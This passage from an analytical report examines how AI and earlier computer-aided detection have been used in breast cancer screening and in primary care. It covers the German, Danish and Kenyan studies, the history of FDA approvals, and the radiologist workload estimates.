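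The researchers checked whether the method would find an effect where none should exist. It found a difference of only 0.8%, which is reassuring. Still, weighting can correct only for influences the researchers recorded. If radiologists switched software after glimpsing something suspicious in an image, neither the readers' identities nor the AI's tag would fully reflect that.

Over half of the extra cancers were in situ, and some of those might never have caused harm. PRAIM's results do not yet include interval cancers, which would help show whether the AI led radiologists to find dangerous cancers earlier.

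### Should anyone read the tagged mammograms?

The researchers also calculated that total reading would have fallen by 56.7% if no human had read the tagged mammograms. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

An operator trying to cut costs could make a strong case from those figures. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms carried the tag and found cancer in only 20 of them, about 1 in 95. If both readers took the average of 39 seconds per tagged mammogram, this required nearly 170 hours of reading per cancer found.

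However, the calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found. If a radiologist missed a tumour because the mammogram was tagged "normal", removing the human read would appear to make no difference in that case. Interval cancers would reveal some of these misses, but a blind audit of tagged mammograms could reveal them sooner.

During the study, Vara updated its product ten times and the AI models three times. An operator that stopped reading tagged mammograms would lose a routine way to notice if a new version had started tagging the wrong ones.

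### Denmark: from two readers to one

Until November 2021, two radiologists read every mammogram in the breast screening programme of Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen. Since then, one radiologist has read those that AI scores as low risk, and two have read the rest with AI assistance.

Vejborg (2026) says in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that the main goal of introducing AI was to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable. Vejborg heads the screening programme, which bought and introduced the software in about three months.

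The region had first used old mammograms from 114,421 women to simulate a plan in which the AI alone read the lowest-risk mammograms and sent the most suspicious ones straight to recall. The plan detected about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a sensitivity of 69.7% against 70.8%), with a quarter fewer false alarms. The region still kept at least one radiologist reading every mammogram, and a radiologist always makes the final decision.

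Vejborg describes the AI as the first reader of low-risk mammograms and the radiologist as the second. As with other forms of triage, a radiologist who is the only human reader knows that the AI's score was low. For higher-risk mammograms, two radiologists still read without seeing each other's opinions, but both have the AI's help.

Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared the last year or so of double reading with the first 11 months of the new system:

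| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False alarms | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Invasive share of cancers found | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median time since previous screening | 845 days | 993 days |

The AI assigned two-thirds of mammograms to single reading, which reduced the number of human reads by 33.5%. The results look excellent, but they also reflect anything else that changed between the two periods compared.

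One such change was that the gap between screenings grew by about five months. A longer gap gives tumours more time to grow, so we would expect radiologists to find more cancers even without AI. Vejborg tried to account for this by comparing women with similar gaps. Among those screened about two and a half years after their previous visit, detection rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000. Among those with gaps closer to three years, it rose from 6.6 to 7.7, but this comparison is weak because very few women in the earlier period had waited that long. The longer gap probably explains some but not all of the increase.

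The size of the fall in recalls also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. Vejborg reports a recall rate of 2.5% in the region's previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020, which is almost the same as the rate with AI. The year just before the change was unusual, so comparing against it exaggerates the improvement.

As in Germany, about half of the additional cancers were in situ. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* summarises an editorial by American radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald, who caution that finding more cancers may not reduce interval cancers or improve women's health. They also point out that 180 days of follow-up is too short to count the cancers that readers missed.

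A larger before-and-after study led by Lauritzen, covering 270,974 women in a programme that used AI for triage and decision support, has followed women for longer. The share of cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 30.3% before AI to 26.7% with it, while detection at screening rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000. If these figures cover the same women, about 2.8 cancers per 1,000 appeared between screenings in both periods, and the share fell because screening found more cancers.

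That result still supports the programme's original aim. Radiologists did 36% less reading, and there was no sign that more cancers were missed. But it gives little support to the claim that the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have appeared before the next screening round.

### What the remaining reader contributes

In the Danish region, the remaining radiologist found few cancers in low-risk mammograms. Up to the end of 2022, 53,438 women had low-risk results. Radiologists recalled 215 of them and found 14 cancers, or about one for every 3,800 mammograms.

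All 14 cancers were new or had changed since each woman's previous mammogram. The radiologists could compare the two sets of images, but the AI had access to only the latest set. This difference in information is the best reason to expect two readers to make different mistakes, so the value of the human read could fall sharply if the AI is updated to use earlier images.

The region soon reduced human reading further. In May 2022, less than six months after introducing the system, it raised the highest score that qualified for single reading from 5 to 7 on the AI's 10-point scale. The change required no new equipment. The system could still be described the same way, with one radiologist reading low-risk mammograms and two reading the others, but "low-risk" now included scores up to 7.

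A rule that guarantees two readers for high-risk cases is weak if the operator can decide how many cases count as high-risk. The region's early figures do not suggest that the new threshold did harm. Still, the total number of reads, together with interval cancers among women who had only one reader, would be a better measure of human oversight than the rule.

### What other programmes have decided

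Europe has no common policy on whether AI may replace a reader:

| Programme | Human reading | Rule or decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Two independent readers during PRAIM | A binding national guideline | To find more cancers and limit false alarms |
| Denmark's Capital Region | One reader for low-risk mammograms, two for others | Regional change in November 2021 | To reduce radiologists' workload |
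| Capio Sankt Göran, Stockholm | One reader plus AI | Hospital change in June 2023 | Followed the hospital's own ScreenTrustCAD trial |
| Ireland | No change announced | The health service was "exploring" AI in October 2026 | Rising demand and a shortage of radiographers |
| Norway and the Netherlands | Two readers | No apparent national decision to replace one | None given |

Germany has the strongest rule of these programmes, and PRAIM had to follow it. The rule prevented the study from reducing the number of reads, so the researchers could only simulate that step. They argue that guidelines should change to bring AI into screening and should define when AI-supported reading could replace two human readers.

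But the German rule, written before AI, required the two radiologists to be independent of each other and did not keep them independent of the AI. For 107,769 women, both radiologists used the Vara viewer, so both could see the same "normal" tag before reading. Neither saw the other's opinion, but a wrong tag could have misled them both.

People usually want to change such rules because of staff shortages. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* notes that several European countries lack breast radiologists. AI that reads mammograms could reduce the need for them.

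The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Ireland's health service is looking at AI partly because it is short of radiographers, the staff who usually take the X-rays. Software that only reads images would not do that job. In the Danish programme, radiographers spend 6 to 10 minutes with each woman, while each radiologist's read takes 1 to 3 minutes. A programme could therefore give up a human read and still be unable to screen more women.

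Britain is continuing to use two readers outside the EDITH trial. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that AI will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

Professional guidance also leaves operators room to choose. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, say that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, provided that programmes closely monitor results, including recalls, biopsies and cancers found. They also say that radiologists may overrule the AI without explaining why in their report. This respects radiologists' judgment, but if nobody records the reasons, programmes will find it harder to tell whether radiologists overrule the AI too often or too rarely.

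### Penda Health: an AI that comments on finished notes

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, adopted AI to catch more errors and did not remove any human work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship and often have no specialist to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review what a clinical officer has written.

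The AI checks the record each time the officer finishes a section, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescriptions. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the record unchanged.

This is a second-reader design in which the officer completes each step before the AI comments on it. The AI's comments on the history can still influence the diagnosis, because they arrive before the officer enters one. The AI is not independent either, because it works from the officer's notes and cannot account for a symptom that the officer never recorded.

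Penda learned that the timing of the comments mattered. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained their plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, and Penda had to coach them to write during the visit. Judging first works best when the AI's comments arrive after the person has recorded a judgment but before they have announced it or acted on it.

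Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Unlike the German and Danish studies, theirs was randomized, with about half of the officers in each clinic assigned to use the AI tool. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI.

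Over the main seven weeks, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. The physicians judged the visits only from the written record, and AI Consult also prompted officers to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in how well officers documented their care. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

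Officers with AI Consult spent longer on each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes for officers without it. The gap was largest in visits where the AI ran many checks, which suggests that officers used the extra time to deal with its comments.

### Getting people to act on the alerts

An earlier version of AI Consult commented only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but it had little effect on treatment errors in its first month (a 4% reduction that could easily be chance).

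Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. The AI also reviewed notes from officers without the tool but didn't show them the results, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so officers who could see the alerts were barely acting on them.

Penda then cut the AI's response time to under three seconds and adjusted the alert thresholds. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and managers sent each officer their rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Because the technical fixes and the coaching overlapped, the study cannot show how much each contributed.

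Not every officer responded. The most diligent tenth ended the study with almost no unresolved alerts. Among those with the highest rate of unresolved alerts, that rate began to rise again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had generally disengaged. This happened within seven weeks, while managers were watching closely. It would not have shown in an average, because most officers were still improving.

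Officers also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the AI's first comment was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who used it and did not fall among the others. If that reflects better judgment, a second-reader design can improve the first reading as well as catch its mistakes, but officers may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

A second randomised study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested nearly the same tool in Penda's clinics a few days after the first ended. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement to encourage its use. They followed 9,347 patients for 14 days to see whether treatment had failed.

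Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of other patients. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

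The quality of the records improved again, but there was no clear evidence about patients' health, so a manager would have to justify the tool by the records. AI Consult cost only 4 cents per patient, and the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups. The extra minutes seen in the first study had almost disappeared. Officers may have become quicker at handling alerts or paid less attention to them.

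Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from this trial and rated 92% of the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officers' response justified in only 28% of cases, which suggests the experts often thought it was not enough to follow part of the advice. The first study measured unresolved alerts differently, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether officers ignored more advice once the extra encouragement stopped.

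Vyonne Njeri, an officer who values the tool, told Michigan Public that an alert about a baby's raised heart rate led her to discover a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. But she finds about half of the AI's recommendations helpful, and her team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves little time to consider the rest.

Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician and researcher who was not involved in the trial, suggested to the broadcaster that a better AI could draft the notes for health workers to edit, so that clinics could save time and see more patients. In a country with few doctors, that could do a lot of good. It would also reverse the order of judgment, because health workers would start from the AI's account of the patient instead of writing their own.

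## The record of earlier computer-aided detection in the United States

American breast imaging has already been through a similar reversal with computer-aided detection (CAD), an older type of pattern-recognition software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. Regulators first approved CAD for use after a radiologist had finished reading the images. About 18 years later, they began approving versions that show their marks from the start. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so any savings had to come from reducing that radiologist's reading time.

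### Approved as a second look

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first CAD system for mammograms in June 1998. R2 Technology's ImageChecker scanned X-ray films and displayed them on monitors with markers over suspicious areas. FDA (1998) describes a fixed order of work in which the radiologist read the films in the usual way, turned on the markers, and then went back to the films to check for anything missed.

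The agency estimated that American screening missed 20 of every 100 cancers, and that radiologists had simply overlooked about half of those 20. In the manufacturer's studies, ImageChecker raised detection from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88.

FDA's approvals specified the order of reading. FDA approved ImageChecker to draw attention to parts of a mammogram after the initial reading, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. In January 2002 it approved two more products, MammoReader and Second Look, with almost the same wording, according to Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* and FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002).

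Second Look's instructions were especially clear that radiologists had to decide, before looking at the marks, whether a woman needed further tests. If they followed this rule, a mark could add a recall, but the absence of a mark could never cancel one. In a study of 3,946 mammograms, ten radiologists recommended further tests or follow-up for 657 women before seeing the marks and 677 afterwards.

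The evidence that Second Look would prevent missed cancers was less direct. The company collected 177 old mammograms with cancers that radiologists had missed, and the software marked 63% of the cancers. The company then estimated how many of the marked cancers a radiologist would have acted on, without observing radiologists use the software on these mammograms. It concluded that Second Look would reduce missed cancers by at least 26%.

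The FDA accepted that Second Look did not increase the risk of missing a cancer "when used as labeled", but little in the product made radiologists follow the label. Second Look printed its marks on paper, and an operator put the printout in the woman's folder for the radiologist, who could look at it before reading the mammogram.

### Insurers paid for the extra work

CAD spread slowly until insurers paid more for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002, Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

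Besides payment, the switch from film to digital mammograms probably helped lead clinics to adopt CAD, because software can analyse digital images without a separate scanning step. Still, practices needed some reason to adopt CAD, because it made reading slower.

Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, summarise two earlier timing studies. Khoo and colleagues found that British radiologists took 25 seconds per film mammogram without CAD and 45 seconds with it. *Interpretation time of computer-aided detection at screening mammography* (2010) timed five radiologists on 267 digital mammograms, and checking the CAD output lengthened their readings by 19%. The check took about 20 seconds in both studies.

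In 2015, Medicare paid roughly $7 per exam for CAD, and many private insurers paid over $20. For an extra 20 seconds of a radiologist's time, $7 is about $1,260 an hour, although the fee also had to cover the software. A practice could therefore make money from using CAD even when the check found nothing.

Because an insurer's payment covered the labour, a practice's share of the harm hardly affected its decision to keep or drop the procedure. But a fee per exam gives a practice no reason to make sure that its radiologists read each exam before looking at the computer's marks, or that the marks help.

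Lehman and colleagues put the total cost at over $400 million a year and argued against continuing to pay extra for CAD. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015), Joshua Fenton, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, urged Congress to end Medicare's coverage. He also argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies prove that they work in practice.

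### What happened to accuracy

Some early clinical studies were encouraging. *Screening mammograms* (2006) covered 21,349 mammograms and found that CAD increased the number of cancers detected from 105 to 113. Other studies of this kind had radiologists record a judgment, look at CAD's marks and then record a second judgment. This method credits CAD with every cancer added at the second step, but it cannot show whether radiologists read as carefully the first time as they would have without CAD.

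The bias could make CAD look either less or more useful than it was. Thomas Gwise, an FDA statistician, pointed out at a 2008 hearing covered by Medical Device Daily that readers might subconsciously compete with the software and search harder than usual, which would reduce its apparent benefit. If readers relaxed because CAD would check the image afterwards, its apparent benefit would increase.

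Comparing ordinary practice with and without CAD avoids this problem, because it measures the final result however the radiologist reached it. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) reports that a team led by Fenton made this comparison in 2007 and found that CAD reduced accuracy by increasing false positives. The team had data on 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres in three states. Seven of the centres started using ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002.

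Lehman and colleagues used a larger and more recent sample. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The two studies produced these results:

| Measure | Seven centres before CAD | Same centres after CAD | Digital mammograms without CAD | Digital mammograms with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
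| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven centres, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth, with no clear gain in cancers found. Only 156 of the women screened there with CAD had cancer, so the study could have missed an improvement in sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues had far more cases and still found no benefit, even after excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD. They also found no increase in recalls. In their data, radiologists using CAD found slightly more in situ cancers (1.2 per 1,000 against 0.9), but not more invasive ones.

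A troubling result comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Under the read-first rule, CAD marks can only add recalls, so they should not lower sensitivity. If the drop was real, either the radiologists did their first readings less carefully or they dismissed some of their own suspicions when the software had marked nothing.

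The second explanation has some support. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it, at least for lesions without calcium deposits. The first explanation is the reduction in effort that Athey and colleagues' model predicts. But the drop may also be an artefact, because the confidence interval is wide, the comparison covers only a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult cases. Lehman and colleagues also advise caution about the drop.

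CAD did better in a British trial. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it in a randomised trial of 31,057 women, and AuntMinnie reports that the two methods performed comparably. The trial tested CAD as a replacement for one of the two human readers, but Britain kept its second reader.

Some American radiologists made a similar comparison to defend CAD. A researcher named Gromet, whose team had compared single reading, single reading with CAD and double reading, said in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* that double reading was impractical for most practices because of cost and staffing, while CAD was widely available and seemed to help patients about as much. For most American practices, the realistic alternative to CAD was therefore a single reading with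 no second opinion.

False marks are the most likely reason that this second opinion added so little. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth, the most optimistic assumption, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. Checking 1,000 mammograms at 20 seconds each would take about five and a half hours, which many programmes would consider worthwhile for one more cancer found. But it is hard to recognise the one correct mark among so many false ones. In a study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks they saw.

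### Did radiologists really read first?

There is little direct evidence on whether radiologists interpreted mammograms before seeing the CAD marks. *Results of a Survey on Digital Screening Mammography* (2008) found that 91% of surveyed radiologists who had CAD for digital mammograms reported using it at least three-quarters of the time, but this does not show when they looked at the marks. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes radiologists as generally viewing the marks after their own interpretation, but does not measure how many did.

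Schwartz and colleagues provide better evidence on the related question of whether radiologists had begun to ignore the marks. The researchers suspected that radiologists did so when there were many. They estimated reading times for 1,832 mammograms from the gaps between ten radiologists' signed reports. Readings took about 4% longer with each additional mark, which suggests that radiologists were still looking at them. Looking at the marks would add time whether radiologists turned them on at the start of a reading or at the end.

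By 2008, the FDA had doubts about whether radiologists always read images before consulting CAD. At a hearing on CAD for lung images, the agency's Sophie Paquerault said that radiologists were not uniform in how they used it, and that second-reader use "may not be adequately controlled at the software level", according to Medical Device Daily. Paquerault also warned that CAD prompts could lead a radiologist to stop before examining the whole chest X-ray, and that CAD for CT scans could make radiologists less interested in abnormalities the software was not designed to find.

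Medical Device Daily's account of the legal dispute at the same hearing reported that regulatory consultant Pat Milbank expected the vast majority of radiologists to follow the label. But Milbank acknowledged that recent articles suggested some were viewing the marks alongside the original images to save time. Neither Milbank nor the FDA gave a count.

Such a count would have been possible, because software that shows its marks only on request could log each request and withhold the marks until the radiologist had entered a judgment. The FDA's advisers instead recommended that manufacturers test mammography CAD with both concurrent and sequential reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD*. The FDA could not legally require studies of a use not on the label, but Milbank thought companies would find it cheaper to comply than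 to sue.

Testing both orders was sensible if some radiologists were already reading concurrently, because any harm from that practice would affect patients. The testing also gave companies a reason to collect the evidence they would need to label their products for concurrent reading.

### Concurrent reading wins approval

In November 2016, the FDA approved QView Medical's QVCAD for automated breast ultrasound, a scan that produces a large stack of images. Earlier CAD systems had worked as second readers. Imaging Technology News (2016) describes QVCAD as the first CAD system to receive full FDA premarket approval for concurrent reading. QVCAD used deep learning, the method behind most current image-reading AI, and showed its marks and a summary image alongside the original scan.

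FDA (2016) approved QVCAD as an aid for finding lesions that mammograms could not show, in scans of women with dense breasts and normal mammograms. Innolitics' *QVCAD SYSTEM* reports that the instructions tell users to review the original images concurrently, and that the marks are not meant for deciding what a suspicious finding is. The company's announcement, however, emphasised shorter reading times. QView Medical (2018) later reported that QVCAD cut reading time by 33% while maintaining accuracy in a University of Chicago study.

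PowerLook Tomo Detection brought concurrent reading to tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast in thin slices. This gives radiologists many more images to review than an ordinary mammogram does. Innolitics' *PowerLook® Tomo Detection Software* reports that the product's main study aimed to show that radiologists were faster with the software and no less accurate.

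The study met both goals. Reading time fell by 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 0.841 to 0.850 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which was enough to establish non-inferiority. Radiologists' sensitivity to individual lesions rose from 0.823 to 0.845. The FDA allowed the company to market the software as an aid for identifying soft-tissue abnormalities during concurrent reading, but not for finding microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer.

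These results look very different from the earlier timings:

| Software and images | When radiologists see the marks | Effect on reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Second Look, film mammograms | After their own reading | 20% longer or less in 92% of cases, by radiologists' own estimates |
| ImageChecker, film mammograms (Khoo and colleagues) | After their own reading | 80% longer |
| CAD, digital mammograms (*Interpretation time of computer-aided detection at screening mammography*) | After their own reading | 19% longer |
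| QVCAD, breast ultrasound | During the reading | 33% shorter |
| PowerLook, tomosynthesis | During the reading | 29% shorter |

The types of image and the quality of the software changed along with the order, so the table cannot show how much time concurrent reading alone saves. But the direction makes sense, because a second-reader tool adds a step to a complete human reading, while a concurrent tool can save time only by changing how the human reads.

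### Productivity or better evidence?

One explanation for the shift is that clinics wanted to read more images with the same staff. Cutting reading time by 29% would let a radiologist read about 41% more exams in a day. The other is that software had improved enough for concurrent reading to be safe, and companies had by then tested it.

The documents for PowerLook suggest that the motive was productivity. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the product says that reading without it "should have no effect on the patient" but might take radiologists more time. By contrast, the agency approved ImageChecker in 1998 because it could reduce delayed diagnoses. PowerLook's designers also limited it to five marks per view after radiologists said that more would be distracting. This limit would help with speed as well as accuracy.

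Companies probably sought approval for concurrent reading to raise productivity, but the FDA would have had little basis for granting it without better evidence on accuracy. The studies also give some assurance that radiologists did not become much less accurate.

But that evidence compares concurrent reading only with unaided reading, so it cannot show whether radiologists would have found more cancers by using the same software as a second reader. If so, concurrent reading saved time but missed some cancers that the slower method could have caught. A new product that matches unaided reading can win approval without anyone measuring this loss.

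Reader studies also don't measure what happens when managers respond to the time saved. If a clinic raises its daily quota by 41%, radiologists have less room to slow down for a difficult case than they had in the study. PowerLook also doesn't help them find microcalcifications, so they still have to search for those unaided while reading the rest of the exam faster.

Federal rules became more flexible in February 2020, when the FDA moved ImageChecker and similar software into a lower-risk category. The rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires manufacturers to describe the intended reading protocol and to show that the software improves readers' performance when they follow the instructions. The category excludes software meant to replace a radiologist's review or to triage cases, but the rule does not require radiologists to make an independent judgment before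 seeing the software's output.

### What carries over to current AI

The poor accuracy of early CAD is weak evidence of what current AI can do. In Schwartz and colleagues' sample, ImageChecker marked 78% of mammograms, with an average of nearly three marks each. In Germany's PRAIM study, the AI rated only about 1.5% of mammograms suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, and more than a third of the women recalled after an alert had cancer. A radiologist has much more reason to take such an alert seriously than a CAD mark. CAD's failure to improve screening therefore shows that a second opinion has to be accurate enough to be worth considering, but it does not show that judging first is useless.

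The weakness of the read-first instruction applies more directly to current AI. A label can tell radiologists to make their own judgment before looking at the computer's output, but after years of near-universal use there was still no reliable figure for how many did. Radiologists in PRAIM lost safety-net alerts when they switched to other software. An organisation that wants independent judgments has to use software that enforces the reading order.

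Payment can also keep a second-reader design in use even when it takes extra time. Buyers today usually expect AI to save labour, so they have less reason to accept 20 more seconds per case unless someone pays for that time. An insurer that wanted to support human oversight could pay for a recorded independent judgment instead of the use of a product, but it would still need blind audits to find out whether the judgments were careful.

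The hardest problem to fix may be that the evidence came after CAD was already widely used. In 2007, when Fenton's team published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice, about nine in ten of the mammography sites in a national survey used it. Lehman and colleagues published their stronger results in 2015, and a 2016 survey of the same sites found that 92.3% were using CAD.

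## Clinician workload, reading speed and skill

Radiologists can judge independently only if they have time for a full reading and can still do one without AI. When American insurers paid for CAD, they in effect paid for some of that time. Many hospitals now have little time to spare, because the number of scans is growing faster than the number of people who can read them.

### The shortage of radiologists

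The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* estimates that the UK has 32% fewer radiology consultants than it needs, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts. The college put the shortfall at 29% in 2024, although it has since refined its method. It expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans has grown by an average of 5.9% a year and the workforce that interprets them by 3.9%.

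About four in five clinical directors, the radiologists who run departments, know of patients who got worse because of delays caused by the shortage. This is a serious argument for letting AI replace a reader, because the time radiologists spend on second readings of mostly normal mammograms could go to patients waiting for a diagnosis.

But the shortage also reflects hospitals' own budgets. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share in 2024. That year, departments spent £362 million on outsourced reporting, temporary doctors and similar measures. The college calculates that this money would have paid the salaries of more than 3,000 consultants, more than the whole shortfall. Under a freeze, a hospital can lose an independent human reading without anyone deciding that it was unnecessary. If a radiologist retires and nobody fills the post, AI may be the only second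 reader available.

The Royal College of Radiologists warned in November 2026 that AI is "not a quick fix" for the shortage. Estimates of how much time AI could save suggest that the college is right, at least for breast screening.

### How much time does replacing a reader save?

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates the saving for Norway, using 2024 data from all 16 Norwegian breast centres. The centres screened 247,122 women, and their software recorded a median of 25 seconds per reading and a mean of 41 seconds. The researchers allowed one minute per reading because radiologists do some of the work outside the recorded time.

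Two one-minute readings per woman come to about 8,240 hours, or 1,177 seven-hour days. The researchers counted 180 such days as one radiologist's working year, so reading took 6.5 radiologist-years. Replacing one reader with AI would save half of that, about 3.3 radiologist-years. This is only 4.5% of radiologists' total work at these centres, because they also examine women with symptoms and carry out other tests.

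Even within screening, reading mammograms is less than half of the work. About 7.2% of mammograms went to a consensus meeting, and the researchers allowed five minutes and an average of 2.5 radiologists for each. The 3.2% of women who were recalled for further tests each took one radiologist about an hour. In total, consensus meetings took 2.9 radiologist-years and recalls took 6.2. If AI halved the human readings and changed nothing else, total screening work would fall by about 21%.

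The researchers also estimated how the workload would change if AI led to more or fewer consensus meetings and recalls. Their totals for these scenarios still include two human readings per woman. Subtracting one of them gives the net effect of replacing a reader:

| Scenario | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Radiologist-years on screening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers, as in 2024 | 7.2% | 3.2% | 15.7 | |
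| One human reader and AI, same rates | 7.2% | 3.2% | 12.4 | −3.3 |
| Fewer meetings and recalls | 5.0% | 2.0% | 9.2 | −6.5 |
| More meetings | 10.0% | 3.2% | 13.6 | −2.1 |
| More meetings and slightly more recalls | 10.0% | 3.6% | 14.4 | −1.3 |
| Many more recalls | 7.2% | 5.5% | 17.0 | +1.3 |

The saving disappears if recalls rise above about 4.8%, which is unlikely because the Swedish trials found little change in recalls. Extra consensus meetings are a more likely problem. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation on British records, replacing a reader increased arbitration by 60%. The same increase in Norway would use up 1.8 of the 3.3 radiologist-years saved, so halving the readings would reduce screening work by only about a tenth. MASAI's 44% reduction in readings would likewise reduce total hours by less than 44%.

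These figures depend on generous time allowances. At the measured average of 41 seconds, replacing a reader would save about 2.2 radiologist-years instead of 3.3. Consensus meetings were also shorter than the researchers assumed, at about two minutes per case, so extra meetings might take less time than the table implies. Software licences, local testing and continuing quality checks would reduce the benefit further, partly because they need radiologists, physicists and IT staff, who are already scarce.

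The saving would also vary widely between centres. Reading took up 5% of radiologists' time at one centre and 21% at another, which had only two full-time positions and screened nearly 16,000 women. A small centre like that has much more to gain from AI than the average centre nationally.

A blind audit in which a second radiologist independently read a random 5% of Norway's mammograms would use 5% of the time saved, or about 200 hours a year. At Norway's 2024 detection rate, the sample would contain about 78 cancers that screening could find. That is too few for precise estimates from a single year, but enough to reveal a serious fault in the AI.

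### Where the saved time goes

Direct evidence on what departments do with time freed by AI is scarce, partly because few of them report freeing any. Three-quarters of British radiology departments now use AI in some form. The Royal College of Radiologists asked clinical directors how each use had affected workload over the previous year:

| Use of AI | Departments using it | Workload fell | No change | Workload rose |
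|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 58% | 13% | 73% | 15% |
| Acquiring images | 41% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Deciding which scans to read first | 26% | 23% | 70% | 8% |
| Staff rotas | 13% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 76% | 0% |

The last three columns cover only departments that use AI for that purpose. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The answers are directors' impressions. Some tools had been in place for only part of the year, so later results could be better.

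The figures for acquiring images suggest that when AI makes a scanner faster, hospitals use some of the saved time to scan more patients. Patients may benefit from getting a scan sooner, but radiologists then have more scans to read and no more time to read them. The college offers this as a possible reason why directors were twice as likely to report a heavier workload as a lighter one.

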